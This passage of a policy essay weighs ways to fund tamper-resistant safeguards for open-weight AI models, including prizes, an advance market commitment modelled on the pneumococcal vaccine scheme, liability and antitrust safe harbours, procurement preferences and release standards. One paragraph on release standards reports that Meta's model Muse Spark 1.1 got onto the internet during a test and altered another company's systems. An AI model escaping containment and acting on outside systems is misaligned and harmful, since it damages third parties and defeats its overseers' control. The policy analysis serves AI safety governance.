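Prizes also favour teams that already have money. The cheapest serious test of filtering at ten times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $1.6 million before salaries. A team with a 10% chance of winning $10 million would win $1 million on average, so it would lose money by entering. Doubling the prize would make entering worthwhile on average, but a university group would still need to find $1.6 million in advance. Prizes are therefore more useful for cheaper problems, such as finding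 new attacks, unless entrants can also get grants.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to pay for a product that meets stated criteria, made before the product exists or before its maker can produce enough of it. Unlike most prizes, it pays for supply as well as invention. One purpose, according to *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), is to prevent "hold-up", in which buyers press a company that has already spent heavily on a vaccine to accept a price that doesn't cover its investment. A company that expects this invests less, or not at all.

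The best-known trial of this approach was for vaccines against pneumococcus. The World Health Organization estimated that this bacterium was killing more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Gavi, an alliance that helps low-income countries obtain vaccines, launched the scheme in 2009.

Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts at no more than $3.50 per dose. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the 200 million needed, secured the same share of the fund, $225 million, as a top-up on its early sales. GSK and Pfizer each made that promise in 2010 and later expanded their supply. By 2016, countries were receiving more than 160 million doses a year. Kremer and colleagues report that the vaccines have reached over 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

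Nobody can say how many of those lives the commitment itself saved. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design it, acknowledge that there is no valid comparison with what would have happened otherwise. As a rough substitute, they used rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. They calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received pneumococcal vaccine at the slower pace. This result is encouraging, but it rests on a comparison with one other vaccine, and Gavi's second evaluation found it plausible that demand would have been high without the commitment.

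*Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity MSF (Doctors Without Borders), is much less favourable. MSF accepts that the scheme increased supply but says it failed to speed up research. One pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and other companies were already developing theirs when the commitment was made. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the money. MSF also blames shortages from 2012 to 2014 for delaying the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

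The two sides largely agree about research. Kremer and colleagues call the vaccine a "technologically close" target because suitable versions were already in late trials, and say the main task for such products is building enough capacity. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, also conclude that the scheme had a limited effect on research but sped up distribution.

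They disagree more about the price. MSF thinks the donors could have paid less if they had had better information on costs. Kremer and colleagues reply that the donors needed to offer enough for companies to take part, which may be well above manufacturing costs. In one of their calculations, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse. But they accept that at least one company would probably have taken less. *Risky business* notes that the manufacturers' costs are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the donors overpaid.

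The American government's orders for Covid-19 vaccines, sometimes cited as better evidence that such promises speed up research, were only one possible reason companies produced the vaccines so quickly. Nagar and colleagues put these orders at $29.2 billion. Companies could also already see enormous demand, and public money had supported the underlying science for decades. Nagar and colleagues conclude that a commitment probably needs research grants alongside it.

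### What a commitment could buy from AI developers

The vaccine evidence suggests using a commitment to spread a safeguard that nearly works rather than to discover one. Filtering hazardous biology from a large model might qualify, because the method exists and the main uncertainty is how well it works at that size. Protection against hacking is much further away. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) found that the best terms depend heavily on how close a product is to completion, so one contract shouldn't try to cover both safeguards.

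Under a commitment to buy safeguards, funders would pay developers to release protected models. The equivalent of the price cap in vaccine purchase commitments would be a requirement that developers publish the safeguard method and let everyone use the model for free.

Paying a fixed sum per model would be a mistake, because a developer could release several small protected models while leaving its best one unprotected. Kremer and colleagues found a similar flaw in a simple subsidy per dose. A sole supplier could keep its production capacity low and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly. They solved this by tying the money to promised capacity. For AI models, a sponsor could pay only developers that promise to protect every model they release for several years, and pay more for models close to the best available.

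Kremer and colleagues also warn that companies with nearly finished products will lobby for specifications that suit them and exclude their rivals. A developer that already filters its data would want the contract to require filtering, even if another method gave better protection. The contract should therefore state how much an attack must cost and let developers choose the method.

Hedlin proposed a much larger commitment in September 2026. The US government would set performance and safety criteria and promise to pay American developers whose open-weight models met them. It would pay on delivery and take no shares in the companies. Hedlin thinks this would need tens of billions of dollars and would help developers who struggle to raise capital because they give their weights away. Twenty billion dollars is more than 1,600 times the AI Safety Fund.

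Most of that money, however, would buy capable American models rather than better safeguards. Its effect on tamper resistance would depend on the safety criteria. If a model could qualify by refusing dangerous requests before anyone modified it, the government might spend billions on models whose safeguards people could remove in minutes. Like the vaccine donors, it might also pay for things companies would have done anyway. Amazon, for example, released Ergo in December without any such promise.

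The proposed commitment would pay nothing to Moonshot or Z.ai. It might still reduce the use of their models if American alternatives became better and cheaper, but an attacker can choose a Chinese model even if most businesses don't. Hedlin also wants to share safety methods with China, which would help more if Chinese developers had a reason to use them. Congress has not voted any money for the commitment.

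### Safe harbours

A government can also create demand for safeguards without buying them. It can offer a safe harbour from liability, which protects developers that meet a stated standard from certain lawsuits. If a developer expects to pay 3 in damages over the life of a model, and a safeguard costing 1 would protect it from those claims, it would pay for the safeguard. But if victims can rarely trace an attack to a particular model, the developer might expect to pay only 0.5 in damages, and the safe harbour wouldn't be worth the cost of the safeguard.

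A safe harbour is therefore only as strong an incentive as the liability it shields developers from. It also gives developers no reason to exceed the standard, and victims bear losses they could otherwise have recovered. In a critique of one proposed framework for governing advanced AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) favours liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor". A narrower safe harbour might protect only developers whose safeguards had passed a recent second-party test, and only for models released before somebody broke the safeguard.

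The Manhattan Institute's October 2026 proposal is also called a safe harbour, but it concerns antitrust law rather than liability for harm. AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models. Under the proposal, companies would get this protection if they promised to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

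This trade could create considerable demand for tamper-resistant safeguards if the evaluators fine-tuned each model before deciding, because a company would then need a good safeguard to meet the terms. If the evaluators tested only the unmodified model, the trade would increase the number of capable open models without making them harder to misuse.

Companies may not want the legal protection enough to accept these terms. They may already have enough room to cooperate, as Miller suggests, and the Senate bill described earlier would require no releases in return. Political support is also weak. According to an October Law360 headline, the Trump administration dismissed a broader request for an exemption as "Moat-Digging", and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) argues against granting one. Neither the Manhattan Institute's proposed trade nor the Senate bill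 is law.

Companies that already release their models and don't need an exemption would gain little from the trade. Chinese developers are the obvious example.

### Procurement preferences

Governments buy a lot of software, and they could prefer models with good safeguards. Hedlin proposes that agencies with a particular need to adapt models or run them on their own computers should prefer secure and capable American open-weight models to closed ones. The proposed preference would build on the Genesis Open Models Initiative, an existing Department of Energy programme that promotes open-weight models.

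A government purchasing preference for models with tamper-resistant safeguards costs little if the government was going to buy something anyway. But an agency can download an open-weight model for free and pay another company to run it, and then the developer that paid for the safeguard receives nothing. To help fund the safeguard, the government would have to buy services from the developer or pay it a fee.

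Like other customers, an agency will care mainly about accidental tampering, so the government would have to add a requirement about deliberate misuse for everyone else's benefit. Procurement is probably a good way to get companies that want government contracts to adopt safeguards. It helps researchers very little, because they would get no money until someone turned their method into a product.

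### Release standards

A release standard would require developers to show that a model is safe enough before publishing its weights. Özcan and colleagues propose several levels of openness, with more capable models needing stronger evidence of safety. This kind of rule would give every developer it covered a reason to pay for safeguards. Developers might also pool money for research, since one successful method could help all of them get permission to release their models.

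The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, runs a voluntary review of new models. According to Forkast, a trade publication, companies give CAISI 30 days' early access to test the models' hacking abilities, but the review covers only closed models. A developer that planned to publish its model's weights would therefore face less scrutiny than one that kept them private.

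Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argued in August that leaving open-weight models out of the review made no sense. During a test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had got onto the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems, and Meta planned to release the weights of the next version. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes a compulsory evaluation for any developer releasing a frontier model in the United States.

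Even a compulsory test might not stop a release. In the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology assessed, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluation ran late. The rule's effect would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. None of these American proposals for compulsory evaluation is law, and the European code of practice described earlier is voluntary.

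The hardest part is deciding how strict the standard should be. No known safeguard has been shown to withstand a well-funded attack on a very large model, so a strict rule today could effectively ban the most capable open models. A lenient rule would reward safeguards that barely work. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics fear rules of this kind would entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. That is a good reason not to let developers of closed models write the test.

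A government could announce a strict standard now and apply it only once someone has shown that a safeguard can meet it. This would avoid an immediate ban, but it would give developers a reason to make sure nobody succeeds. The policy would work better alongside prizes or grants for independent researchers, who would not have to comply with the standard themselves.

Foreign developers limit how much any national standard can achieve. In June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to two of its closed models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No government can force such a shutdown once people have downloaded a model's weights. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models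 for American AI* says that foreign open models will remain available whatever rules the United States imposes on its own developers.

Rules for domestic companies could indirectly affect foreign models. If American companies could host only models that met the standard, Moonshot would have to protect its models or lose some American customers. An attacker could still download an unprotected model elsewhere, but Moonshot might find it simpler to publish one protected version for everyone. Its decision would depend on how much the American market was worth to it.

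### Comparing the options

| Instrument | Who pays | What it suits | What someone must measure | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dues with matching | Members and taxpayers | Discovery, shared tests | Members' contributions | Can join if admitted |
| Levy | Developers or hosts in the country | Discovery, shared tests; adoption with a rebate | Revenue, training costs or hosting; with a rebate, also whether a model is protected | Partly, through local business |
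| Assurance contract | Those who pledge; a sponsor risks the bonus | A single research programme, or adoption | Pledges, and later compliance | Can pledge, but enforcement is hard |
| Prize | A sponsor | Discovery | Whether a safeguard passes | Can win if eligible |
| Advance market commitment | Taxpayers or donors | Adoption | Whether a released model passes | Can be paid, but not under Hedlin's terms |
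| Liability safe harbour | Developers, and victims who can't sue | Adoption | Whether a model meets the standard | Only if victims can realistically sue |
| Procurement preference | Government buyers | Adoption | Whether a model meets the requirement | Can sell if eligible, but not under Hedlin's terms |
| Release standard | Developers | Adoption, and some discovery | Danger after tampering | Partly, through local business |

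Every instrument except dues can require a test of the safeguard itself, if levies include rebates and pledges cover adoption. But only dues and levies are well suited to paying for such tests every year, so a government that began with a prize or a release standard would soon have to fund the testers as well.

The instruments also differ in when the money arrives. Dues and levies arrive before the research is done, so researchers can spend them on an experiment that may fail. With a prize or a purchase commitment, researchers have to find the money first. With a release standard, they depend on developers deciding that research is cheaper than keeping their models closed. The timing matters a lot in this field because academics and charities do much of the published work.

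Foreign developers can accept an offer of money even when a government has no power to regulate them. Covering Moonshot's costs could reduce the danger from released models more than a much larger payment to an American company with less capable models. American taxpayers would probably object to subsidising a Chinese competitor. A charity might be freer to pay, but it would still need to check American law, and Moonshot would have to agree to let outsiders test the model.
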